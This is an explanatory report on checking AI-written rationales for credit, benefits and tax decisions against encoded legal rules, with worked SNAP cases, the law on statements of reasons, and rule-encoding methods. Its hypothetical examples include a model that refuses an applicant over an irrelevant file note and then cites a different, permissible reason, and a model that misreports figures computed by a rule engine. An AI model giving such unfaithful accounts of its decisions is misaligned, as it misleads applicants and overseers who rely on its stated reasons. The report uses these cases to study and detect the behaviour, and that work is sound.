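# Checking model-written rationales against encoded rules in credit, benefits and tax decisions

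## Decisions by rule, and the reasons models write for them

Lenders, benefits offices and tax authorities decide many cases by applying written rules to a few facts about a person, such as income, household size or filing date. When they decide against the person, the law usually requires them to give reasons. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now draft some of those reasons and in some cases also recommend the decision. Many of the rules are exact enough to encode in software, which can then check part of a model's rationale against the rules that govern the case.

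On June 30, 2020, San Diego County notified a man living alone that it was stopping his food assistance from CalFresh, California's branch of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). The county's only explanation was that his "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". He appealed and lost. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) uses the notice and the hearing record as the worked example for a system that checks such explanations by machine. A language model probably did not write the county's explanation in 2020, but one easily could today, and the check would run the same way.

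A program could verify quite a lot in it, given the figures from the hearing. The man worked 14 hours a week at Target for $12 an hour, which the county converted to $728.11 a month. He also received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks, or $1,950.30 a month. A program can redo those conversions, add them up to $2,678.41, compare the total with the limit, and confirm that California's manual makes a household above the limit ineligible. The man said someone had told him that unemployment benefits would not count, but a program can also confirm that the manual lists them as income.

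A check against encoded rules cannot settle some other questions. Only the man and his payers know whether the money was arriving (he agreed that it was). The manual counts only income that the recipient "reasonably anticipates", and he told the hearing that his unemployment benefits might end that month. It takes judgement to decide whether income that may stop within weeks is reasonably anticipated, and lawyers call such a phrase open-textured. The county's one sentence also doesn't show which income limit it meant. The ordinary limit for one person was $1,354, but some households had a status that raised it to $2,082. The county's working used the lower figure, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's example uses the higher. The man's income was over both limits, so the choice made no difference to him, but it would have decided the case for someone on $1,700 a month.

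### The working vocabulary

A *rationale* is a model's written reasons for a decision, whether or not the model made the decision. The county's sentence would be a rationale if a model had written it. A *rule base* is the set of statutes, regulations or policy that apply, written in a form that a program can execute or reason over. For example, a CalFresh rule base might state that an applicant is not eligible if gross income is above the limit for the household's size. A *rule engine* is software that applies the rule base to the facts of a case and returns an outcome. Given a gross income of $2,678.41 and a household of one, it returns "not eligible". Some governments publish or maintain official rules as executable software alongside the text, a practice called *rules as code*.

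*Formalisation* means translating ordinary text into logic, whether the text is a rule, a fact or a rationale. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla had OpenAI's o1 model do this once for the paragraph in California's manual and once for the county's sentence. Both came out as the same formula:

Implies(GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize), Not(Applicant_Eligible))

A *solver* is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The two researchers gave their solver the rule, the man's figures, the county's reason and the outcome, and it found no conflict. When they changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver reported a contradiction and traced it to the manual's paragraph on gross income, since an explanation about excess income cannot support an approval.

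"No conflict" means only that the county's sentence is consistent with the rules and the figures in the file. A consistent sentence can still be a bad reason in several ways.

### Four questions about one reason

A person who gets a refusal can ask four questions about the reason given. Are the stated facts true? Is the reason good in law, meaning that the rules attach this result to those facts? Is it complete, or does an unmentioned rule also prevent approval? Did it drive the decision? If it did, researchers call the rationale *faithful*. People often confuse these questions, partly because a good notice passes all four tests, but a rationale can fail any one of them and pass the other three.

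Suppose a food programme limits a person living alone to a gross income of $2,000 a month and savings of $3,000. Dana applies, and a model decides her case and writes to her: "We refused your application because your gross income of $2,300 a month is above the limit of $2,000."

Suppose Dana gave up one of her two jobs in the spring and now earns $1,700, but her file still lists $2,300. An income of $2,300 would bar her, no other rule does, and the model did refuse her because of that figure, so the letter's only error is her income. Checking the letter against the rules will not reveal this error, because the rules contain no information about Dana's jobs.

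Now suppose the $2,300 is correct, but the limit rose to $2,400 last month and the model used the old one. The model's reason is then legally wrong, and a rule base with the current limit catches the mistake immediately.

If the limit is $2,000 again and Dana has $5,000 in the bank, the model stops at the income test and doesn't check her savings. The refusal letter is true and lawful, and it accurately explains why she was refused. But when Dana cuts her hours and applies again, she is refused a second time because of her savings. The first letter didn't give her *recourse*, a change she could make that would alter the outcome.

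In the last version, Dana's savings are $500 and income is the only test she fails. But the model had read her whole file, including an old note about an overpayment, and because of that note it would have refused her even with an income of $1,500. It then cited her income, the reason that happened to be available under the rules. The letter's figures and law are correct, and it omits no rule that bars her, because the note isn't a ground for refusal under the rules. Relying on the note may not have harmed Dana, who was ineligible anyway, but it would harm the next applicant with the same sort of note and an income of $1,500.

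Whether the stated facts are true probably deserves more scrutiny than discussions of rules and logic tend to give it. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, agencies deny one in three SNAP applicants because they don't complete the process, not because they are ineligible. A denial letter might cite a missing payslip, which can be a legally valid reason even when the applicant qualifies for food assistance. If the payslip arrived but a clerk mislaid it, the letter is also false, and checking it against a rule base won't reveal the error.

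### Who decides and who explains

How many of the four questions stay open depends on how an agency or company divides the work between a model and a rule engine.

In the simplest arrangement, one model reads the file, decides, and explains the decision. All four questions are then open, because the same system that may have misread the law also writes the account of how it applied the law. Nevada's unemployment appeals come fairly close to this. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described a plan for a Google-run tool to review the documents and the evidence from the hearing, look up the relevant state law, and draft a ruling, which a human referee has to sign. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and the human review would take another 10 to 30 minutes.

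Formally, the model writes a draft and the referee makes the decision. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for an award, describes an even more modest role for the tool, which summarises and recommends while referees keep full authority. The entry also credits the tool with cutting turnaround times by up to 75%, which is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's later report that staff had been testing it on old appeals and would start using it in the coming weeks. How well the referee's signature protects against errors depends on how carefully the referee checks the draft. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, worried that reviewers would trust the draft too much.

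The contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. This standard measures outcomes, but a draft can reach the right outcome for a legally wrong reason. In testing, the tool sometimes referred to an incorrect Nevada law, and it failed to gather information from all of the appeal documents, so the facts it relied on were also in doubt. The agency's director told the newspaper that both problems were fixed.

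In a second arrangement, the rule engine makes the decision and the model only explains it. TurboTax, Intuit's American tax-filing software, works this way. In the AI Engineer conference talk *How Intuit uses LLMs to explain taxes to millions of taxpayers* (2025), the Intuit engineer Jaspreet Singh said the company's tax engine does every calculation and passes the results to a model, Claude, which explains the customer's refund in plain language. Tax analysts write the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently file taxes with federal tax explainers*, the material behind the engine runs to more than 100,000 pages. This source is also an advertisement, since Anthropic makes Claude.

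This largely settles what drove the decision. The engine did, and at least its owner can inspect its steps. The model could still misreport those steps. An audience member asked Singh what happens if the engine computes $11,235 and the model writes $11,100. Singh answered that a filter checks each response for invented numbers before the customer sees it, but gave no figure for how many it catches. A filter for numbers would also miss a correct number with the wrong explanation, such as a child credit that the model attributes to the customer's age. Singh's assurance covered only the prepared explanations. Customers can also type in their own questions (the example was "Can I deduct my dog?"), and the range of possible answers to those is much wider.

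Completeness depends on how the engine works. If it stops at the first test a person fails, as the model did with Dana's income, the explanation will stop there too. The engine doesn't make the facts any more certain. Whether the explanation gets the law right now depends on the rule base instead of the model, and rule bases contain mistakes, so a model can faithfully explain a wrong decision. *I just wanted to give up* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports on Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan who was eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state denied her coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, and reversed the decision only after she had pushed back for months.

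It also helps if somebody understands the engine. The lawyer Kevin De Liban sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set people's Medicaid home-care hours. He recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half after the algorithm came into use, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

In the third arrangement, the model and the rule engine each work out the outcome without access to the other's answer, and a program compares the two. If they differ, at least one is wrong and a person can investigate. Agreement is decent evidence that the outcome is lawful, provided that the two don't share a mistake, which they easily might. If Dana's file has the old $2,300 in it, for example, both will refuse her. Agreement also reveals little about the reasons, because the engine could refuse her over income and the model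 over the note about the overpayment, and the comparison would still record a match. It therefore doesn't establish whether the facts are right, whether the letter is complete or what drove the model's answer. It tests only whether the outcome is lawful, and to test the stated reason against the law, someone has to formalise the rationale itself.

Michigan has a similar but looser arrangement. Its Case Accuracy Review Assistant uses AI alongside rules-based indicators to flag possible errors in a SNAP case before approval, and an eligibility specialist decides. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake reported 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a review. State officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. There is also reason for caution about which cases agencies choose to check with such tools. Under a 2025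 federal law, states with high payment error rates will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and the main error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly refused. A comparison run only on approvals would miss cases like Dana's.

Several of the best-documented uses fit none of these arrangements, because the model only advises or retrieves information. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced the SNAP Policy Navigator with Anthropic. A caseworker can ask, for example, how a change in a client's income affects their benefits, and Claude answers in plain language with cited sources and suggested next steps. Jana Rhyu of Code for America said in GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) that the caseworker gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility".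 The partners also plan tools that review eligibility documents and draft messages to recipients. With these tools, the caseworker would make the decision after the model reviews the documents and before it drafts the message.

TD Bank's first AI agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, according to Crosman (2026) in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. This work informs the lending decision but doesn't make it. Lenders have a legal reason not to automate much further, because American law and regulators still look for a person to hold responsible for a mortgage (Finkelstein, 2026, *Wither AI*).

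Sometimes the person who gets the letter cannot find out which arrangement produced it. In Britain, Thomas Elsbury suspected that the tax authority, HMRC, was using generative AI in its letters about tax relief for research and development. The letters had American spellings and inconsistent reasoning, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny that it held any information on the matter. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to confirm whether it did. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that their check works on the text of an explanation, whatever system or official produced the decision, so it needs the letter, the facts and the rules. But finding out what drove the decision requires access to whatever made it, which an outsider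 like Elsbury could not identify.

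## What the law requires a statement of reasons to say

Thomas Elsbury could not find out whether a machine had written his letters from HMRC. An American borrower might not find out either, but the lender would have to name the grounds that counted against the borrower. Benefits offices have to give a reason early enough for the person to contest it. American tax law also requires a reason, but the notice remains valid even if the reason is poor. When automation is used, European Union law gives people a right to learn how it processed their data.

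### Credit: the reasons that counted

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to tell people why they had been refused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, now implements the Act through Regulation B. Section 1002.9 of the regulation sets out the duty to give reasons, and the letter that fulfils it is called an adverse action notice.

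Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, it can either state its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. (Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask in writing.) A lender can therefore lawfully wait nearly three months after a refusal before writing any reasons. If a model writes them then from the file alone, it is reconstructing a decision it may have no record of.

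The statement must be "specific" and give the principal reason or reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they missed the passing score. A rule check could accept either reason, because in credit the rule base is largely the lender's own policy. If that policy requires 620 points and the applicant has 590, "you did not reach our minimum score" is true and follows from the policy, but it doesn't satisfy the regulation.

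Regulation B doesn't fix the number of reasons, though the official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Separately, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries. Listing those factors doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because they explain why the score was low rather than why the lender refused credit.

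The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, for example, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

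Some lenders score an application first and then review the file. If the application passes the scoring but fails the review, the stated reasons must come from the review, even if both stages looked at the same factors. Suppose a rule engine passes a borrower whose income is just above the minimum, and a model then recommends refusal because of an old overdraft. A letter that gives the borrower's modest income as the reason would break the rule. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it.

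The commentary was evidently not written with language models in mind, and it isn't obvious how to classify them under it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that revised other parts of the regulation, keeps a distinction between scoring systems that meet certain statistical criteria and all other systems, which it calls judgmental. A model that reads a loan file and recommends refusal would probably count as judgmental by default. For judgmental systems, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, but if the lender simply adopts the model's answer, there may be no such person. The general rule about factors "actually considered" presumably covers that case.

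### Why a credit notice has to be faithful

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that these provisions amount to a duty of faithfulness. Its first argument is based on their wording. Whether a system "actually scored" a factor is a fact about the system, so a stated reason meets the requirement only if it matches what the system did. A reason that would have justified the refusal but played no part in it doesn't qualify.

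They also argue that inaccurate reasons undermine the law's purposes. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they must explain a refusal. This doesn't work if a lender can write "income" when the real ground was race. Notices should also show people where they fell short, so that they can improve their application or correct an error. A reason that played no part in the decision is little help with either.

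The law's wording seems largely sufficient to support requiring notices to give the real reasons for a decision. The argument that this requirement deters discrimination is weaker, since a lender willing to discriminate is presumably also willing to write a false letter, and the applicant can't inspect the system to catch the lie. But this is a reason to test whether notices are faithful rather than to drop the requirement.

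A harder problem is that the duty can have more than one right answer. The commentary accepts several methods of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that group's average. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 20 for credit history, while people who narrowly passed average 18 and 26, and all applicants average 19 and 34. The larger shortfall is residence in the first comparison (8 points against 6) and credit history in the second (14 against 9). A lender that gives a single reason could apparently defend either one.

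Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness requirement is not fully specified. The notice has to match the system's behaviour, but the general requirement doesn't specify which comparisons show a match. A tester therefore needs to know which method the lender adopted before calling a notice unfaithful. Both of the commentary's methods assume that each factor earns its own points, but a language model that reads a file doesn't produce points.

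### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB addressed algorithms directly in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it added that a lender could not just tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if that item didn't reflect the real reason. Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the agency's notice, under which the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but the agency is not to enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents.

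The duty still applies, because the circulars only interpreted it. The regulation and its commentary contain no exception for systems too complicated to explain. But applicants can no longer point to an official document that rejects complexity as an excuse, and a lender might now be more tempted to try it.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B, but it didn't change section 1002.9 or the commentary on it. It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes reserved for disadvantaged groups. It also removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others without good reason.

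Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or sex. Proving intent requires showing what the lender relied on, so an accurate notice is probably more valuable as evidence now that the effects test is gone.

Fair housing groups sued over the rule change in Washington in May, Casey (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second case on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The October complaint challenges only the three changes described above, so a ruling for the plaintiffs would restore the old provisions without changing the duty to give reasons.

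A separate rule of May 1, 2026 cut back the data lenders must report on small-business loans. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists the reasons for denial among the items dropped. Businesses still have a right to be told the reasons, but regulators lose a source of data for comparing different lenders' reasons.

### Benefits: a reason in time to contest it

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing, and timely notice detailing its reasons, before it cuts off their benefits. The Court observed that recipients who challenged cut-offs had argued that the agency had the facts wrong or had misapplied the rules to them. The official who decides after the hearing must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented there, and must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it, though a full legal opinion isn't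 necessary.

Under 7 CFR 273.13, the federal regulation for SNAP notices, a state must usually give a household at least 10 days' notice before reducing or stopping its food assistance partway through an approved period. The notice must explain in easily understandable language what the state proposes to do, why, and how to ask for a hearing. It must also say that benefits can continue in the meantime, and that the household may have to repay them if it loses.

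A household has 90 days to request a hearing, and the state then has 60 days to hold it and decide. But to keep its benefits at the old level in the meantime, the household generally has to ask before the notice period ends. That may leave as little as 10 days to read the reason, judge whether it is wrong, and weigh the risk of having to repay the benefits if it loses. A false or confusing reason can lead someone to give up food assistance that the law entitles them to. It would be much better to check the reason before the letter goes out than after an appeal.

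New applicants have less protection. The state must process an application within 30 days, or within 7 for households in the most urgent need, and must explain the basis for any denial. Applicants can also ask for a hearing, but they have no existing benefits to continue while they wait.

SNAP's notice regulation requires the reason but does not expressly require the calculation or the rule behind it. San Diego County's one sentence about gross income arguably met that standard, even though it left unclear which income limit the county had used. Medicaid's regulation, 42 CFR 431.210, requires both a clear statement of the specific reasons and the specific regulations that support the action. A checking program can therefore look up the regulation cited in a Medicaid notice but may have to guess which rule the office applied in a SNAP notice.

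Neither regulation expressly requires the office to list every rule that bars the person, so a letter like the one that omitted Dana's savings could comply. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) calls the property such a letter lacks "recourse validity". The regulations also do little to ensure faithfulness, because a hearing mainly concerns whether the person qualifies. An office that had relied on the old note in Dana's file would probably still win.

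### Tax: a reason is due, but the notice survives without it

Section 7522 of the Internal Revenue Code requires certain notices from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to state the amounts of tax, interest and penalties claimed and describe the basis for them. It covers the notice of deficiency, which usually gives the taxpayer 90 days to petition the Tax Court before paying, and the letters the IRS generates when a return doesn't match what an employer or bank reported. Under the same section, an inadequate description does not invalidate the notice.

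A poor description can still shift the burden of proof to the IRS, which gives the agency a practical reason to be complete. Normally the taxpayer has to prove that the IRS is wrong. In *Shea v. Commissioner* (1999), the Tax Court held that the IRS bears the burden of proof if it relies on a basis that the notice failed to describe and that requires different evidence.

The Tax Court is much less concerned with faithfulness. Since *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), it has generally declined to examine the IRS's motives for issuing a notice of deficiency or the evidence the agency used. The court decides for itself whether the person owes the tax. If the tax was due, the assessment would therefore stand even if the notice gave a basis that had nothing to do with why the IRS acted, whereas a lender that misstated its reasons in this way would violate Regulation B.

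Congress has set stricter requirements for the letters the IRS sends when it corrects a mathematical or clerical error on a return. The IRS can bill the taxpayer for such a correction without a notice of deficiency, and the taxpayer has 60 days to object. The IRS MATH Act, which became law in November 2025 and applies to notices sent more than a year later, requires these letters to describe the error in plain language, identify the line of the return and the section of the Code, and set out the computation. A program could check a letter against most of these requirements.

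When a French public body bases a decision about a person on an algorithm, it must state this in the decision, under article L311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. On request, the body must also disclose the rules and data it used, and the parameters and weights it applied to the person's case. The duty covers tax, benefits and other public decisions, with exceptions for matters such as detecting offences.

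In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. The Council's reason was that the body must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked. A language model doesn't normally change its weights while in use, so the ban on self-revision may not apply to it, but the requirement for a detailed explanation might.

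### European Union: how the automation worked

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both lenders and public offices. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise the practice. When someone faces such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has one month to answer and can extend this by two more.

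In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had calculated a score, and a lender had then refused a loan. The ruling limits a bank's ability to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on each refusal. The same reasoning could well apply to a model that only recommends, if officials almost always adopt its recommendations.

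*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

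"Actually applied" is close to Regulation B's "actually scored", and both require faithfulness. The Court's suggestion about different data goes further than American credit law, because it could show the person how to get approved. A lender that gives only "length of residence" as its reason satisfies Regulation B's commentary but would probably not satisfy the Court.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk uses include deciding eligibility for essential public benefits and assessing consumers' creditworthiness,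 but not ordinary tax assessment. Article 86 would probably not cover a model that only writes the letter after a rule engine has made the decision.

Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and benefits. The proposal would not change the date for Article 86, but it would postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. It is unclear how useful the right in Article 86 would be in the meantime.

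A tester can turn each of these duties into a property to look for, but a rule base can test only some of them.

| What the law asks for | Property | Can a rule base test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit: a specific reason (Regulation B) | Legal basis | Partly. It can match the reason to the lender's encoded policy, but the reason may still be too vague |
| Credit: only factors "actually considered or scored" | Faithfulness | Only if a rule engine made the decision |
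| Credit: no principal reason left out | Completeness and faithfulness | Only if a rule engine made the decision |
| Benefits: the reason for a cut (SNAP), with the regulation (Medicaid) | Legal basis | Yes, except where a term is open-textured |
| Benefits: facts that hold up at a hearing (*Goldberg*) | Truth | No. It can only catch figures that conflict with the file |
| Tax: the basis and the amounts (section 7522) | Legal basis | Yes, including the arithmetic |
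| Tax: every basis that the IRS will rely on (*Shea*) | Completeness | Partly. It can list the possible grounds, but not the ones the IRS will choose |
| France: the rules and parameters applied to the person | Faithfulness | Yes, if the encoded rules are the ones that ran |
| EU: the procedure "actually applied" (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) | Faithfulness | Only if a rule engine made the decision |
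| EU: how different data would have changed the result | Faithfulness | Only if a rule engine made the decision, by running it again on changed facts |
| EU: the AI system's role (Article 86) | Faithfulness | No. This takes records of how the organisation used the system |

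## Encoding statutes and policy as executable rules

Most of those tests need a rule base. To turn a provision into code, the writer identifies the result it controls (such as "not eligible"), lists the facts that the result depends on, gives each fact a type (a sum of money, a date, a yes or no), and sets out the conditions that connect the facts to the result. The writer also has to search the rest of the law for definitions and exceptions, and record the period when each version applies. Language models can draft this code from the text of a policy, but even a simple rule involves several choices that a person still has to approve.

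### One SNAP rule and two households

SNAP has two income tests, one for gross income (before deductions) and one for net income (after deductions). Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 273.9 Income and deductions*, most households must pass both tests, but a household with an elderly (60 or older) or disabled member has to pass only the net test.

The gross income limit is 130% of the federal poverty guideline, and the net income limit is 100%. The dollar amounts change every October. Until the end of September 2027, a household of two in most of the country may have a gross income of up to $2,345 a month and a net income of up to $1,804, according to *SNAP* (2026), a US Department of Agriculture memo to the state agencies that run the programme.

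A first attempt at encoding the gross test might be:

Implies(GrossIncome > GrossLimit(HouseholdSize), Not(Eligible))

The formula that o1 produced from California's manual has the same form. Now suppose that a couple, both aged 34, live on one wage of $2,400 a month. Next door, a woman of 34 earns the same amount and lives with her mother, who is 67 and has no income. The mother and daughter buy and cook their food together, so SNAP treats them as one household. Both households are over $2,345, and the formula makes both ineligible. This is right for the couple but wrong for the mother and daughter, so the writer adds the exception:

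Implies(And(GrossIncome > GrossLimit(HouseholdSize), Not(HasElderlyOrDisabledMember)), Not(Eligible))

The net test needs its own formula, which has no such exception:

Implies(NetIncome > NetLimit(HouseholdSize), Not(Eligible))

To get from gross to net, SNAP deducts 20% of earnings, which is $480 here, and a standard $217. (It also allows deductions for costs such as high rent, which neither household needs in this example.)

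| | Couple, both 34 | Woman of 34 and mother of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gross test without the exception | Not eligible | Not eligible (wrong) |
| Gross test with the exception | Not eligible | Does not apply |
| Net income | $1,703 | $1,703 |
| Net test (limit $1,804) | Passes | Passes |
| Result of both tests | Not eligible | No bar on income grounds |

"No bar on income grounds" is weaker than "eligible", and none of the three formulas can produce the second conclusion. The statute behind the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, has the same structure, listing the conditions under which a household "shall be ineligible". A partial rule base can therefore confirm some refusals but no approvals. To conclude that a household qualifies, a program also needs every other test, including those for savings, immigration status and work, and a rule that a household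 passing all of them is eligible.

The writer also has to get rounding and cutoffs right. The poverty guideline for two people is $21,640 a year, and 130% of that, divided by 12, is $2,344.33, which the regulation rounds up to $2,345. A program that rounded to the nearest dollar would refuse a household with exactly $2,345. Under *Income Eligibility Standards* in Louisiana's policy manual, a household fails only if it is over the limit by a dollar or more. The manual also exempts a household from the gross test if a member is 59 but will turn 60 before the end of the month of application. A program that compared the person's current age with 60 would miss this exemption.

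Some households are "categorically eligible", generally because they already receive certain other assistance. The federal regulation exempts them from both income tests, so the writer has to go back and add another condition to both formulas. Louisiana also has a broader category with a gross income limit of 200% of the poverty guideline, similar to the higher limit in the San Diego case, which requires revising the rules again.

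### Default logic

Reopening rules is tolerable when there are three of them but much harder in a long statute, where an exception may come pages after the rule it changes. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) illustrates the problem with section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profits from selling a home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit from income tax if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2) raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions, and (b)(4) does the same for some widowed people. Paragraph (b)(3) removes the exemption if the seller used it on another home in the past two years.

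If a programmer translates each paragraph into a plain implication, the results conflict. One formula sets the cap at $250,000 for a qualifying sale, and another sets it at $500,000 for a qualifying couple. A couple who meet both conditions would have two different caps, and a solver would report a contradiction within the rules before checking any rationale.

The programmer could fix this the same way as the SNAP rule, by adding "and not a qualifying couple" to the formula for (b)(1), then "and not a qualifying widow or widower", and so on. But the code for (b)(1) would contain pieces of several other paragraphs, so a lawyer could no longer compare it with the text of (b)(1) alone. If Congress amended (b)(4), the programmer would have to remember to change the code for (b)(1) too. This matters for software that lasts for decades while the rules change, often yearly, as the abstract of a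 talk at the programming conference ECOOP (2026) points out.

*Default logic* avoids the rewriting by allowing rules that hold unless something defeats them. Merigoux and colleagues write a default as *a : b / c*, meaning that if *a* holds and *b* is consistent with the known facts, *c* follows. For the cap, *a* is "this is a qualifying sale", *b* is "no special cap applies", and *c* is "the cap is $250,000". Prioritised default logic also ranks the defaults, so that the $500,000 rule takes precedence when both apply. Each exception can stay in its own paragraph, as in the statute.

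In default logic, unlike ordinary logic, adding a fact can remove a conclusion. Suppose a program is given only the fact that two people made a $400,000 profit on a qualifying sale. It exempts $250,000 and taxes $150,000. If we add that they are a married couple who meet the conditions in (b)(2), it exempts the whole profit. If we then add that they used the exemption on another home 18 months earlier, it taxes all $400,000 (unless a further exception applies, such as the one for people who had to move because of their health).

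Catala is a programming language built around this logic. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together and put the code for each paragraph next to its text. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of choosing one. *CUTECat* (2024) explains that the compiler translates the code into a mainstream language such as C or Python, so an agency can use it within existing software. Merigoux and colleagues proved by computer that the core steps of this translation preserve the program's meaning. Their proof doesn't cover the step from English to Catala, where a person may have misread the statute.

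### From the British Nationality Act to PolicyEngine

Researchers were encoding statutes long before Catala. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, estimated that the complete Act needed about 500 rules. The computer they used could hold roughly 150, enough to cover how people acquire citizenship. A user could enter a person's details, get an answer, and ask for a list of the rules and facts the program had used to reach it. That list is close to what a checker of rationales needs.

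The group handled most exceptions through *negation as failure*, in which a program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. This works well unless a fact is missing. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents are unknown, a program cannot prove that either of them qualifies. Using simple negation as failure, it would conclude that neither does, treat this as proof of the contrary, and deny the baby citizenship. The Act is meant to do the opposite, and the researchers avoided this error by having the program ask the user.

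A SNAP program could make the same mistake. If the mother's age were missing from the file, the program would fail to prove that she was over 60, treat that as false, and refuse the household. The IRS's Direct File software held its tax rules in a fact graph, which was built to avoid this. The graph stores each item on a return as a fact that the taxpayer enters or the software derives from other facts, and it tracks which facts are still incomplete. Direct File let people in 12 American states file their federal returns for free in 2024, and in 25 states in 2025. The IRS published the code in May 2025 and told the states that November that it would not offer the service in 2026.

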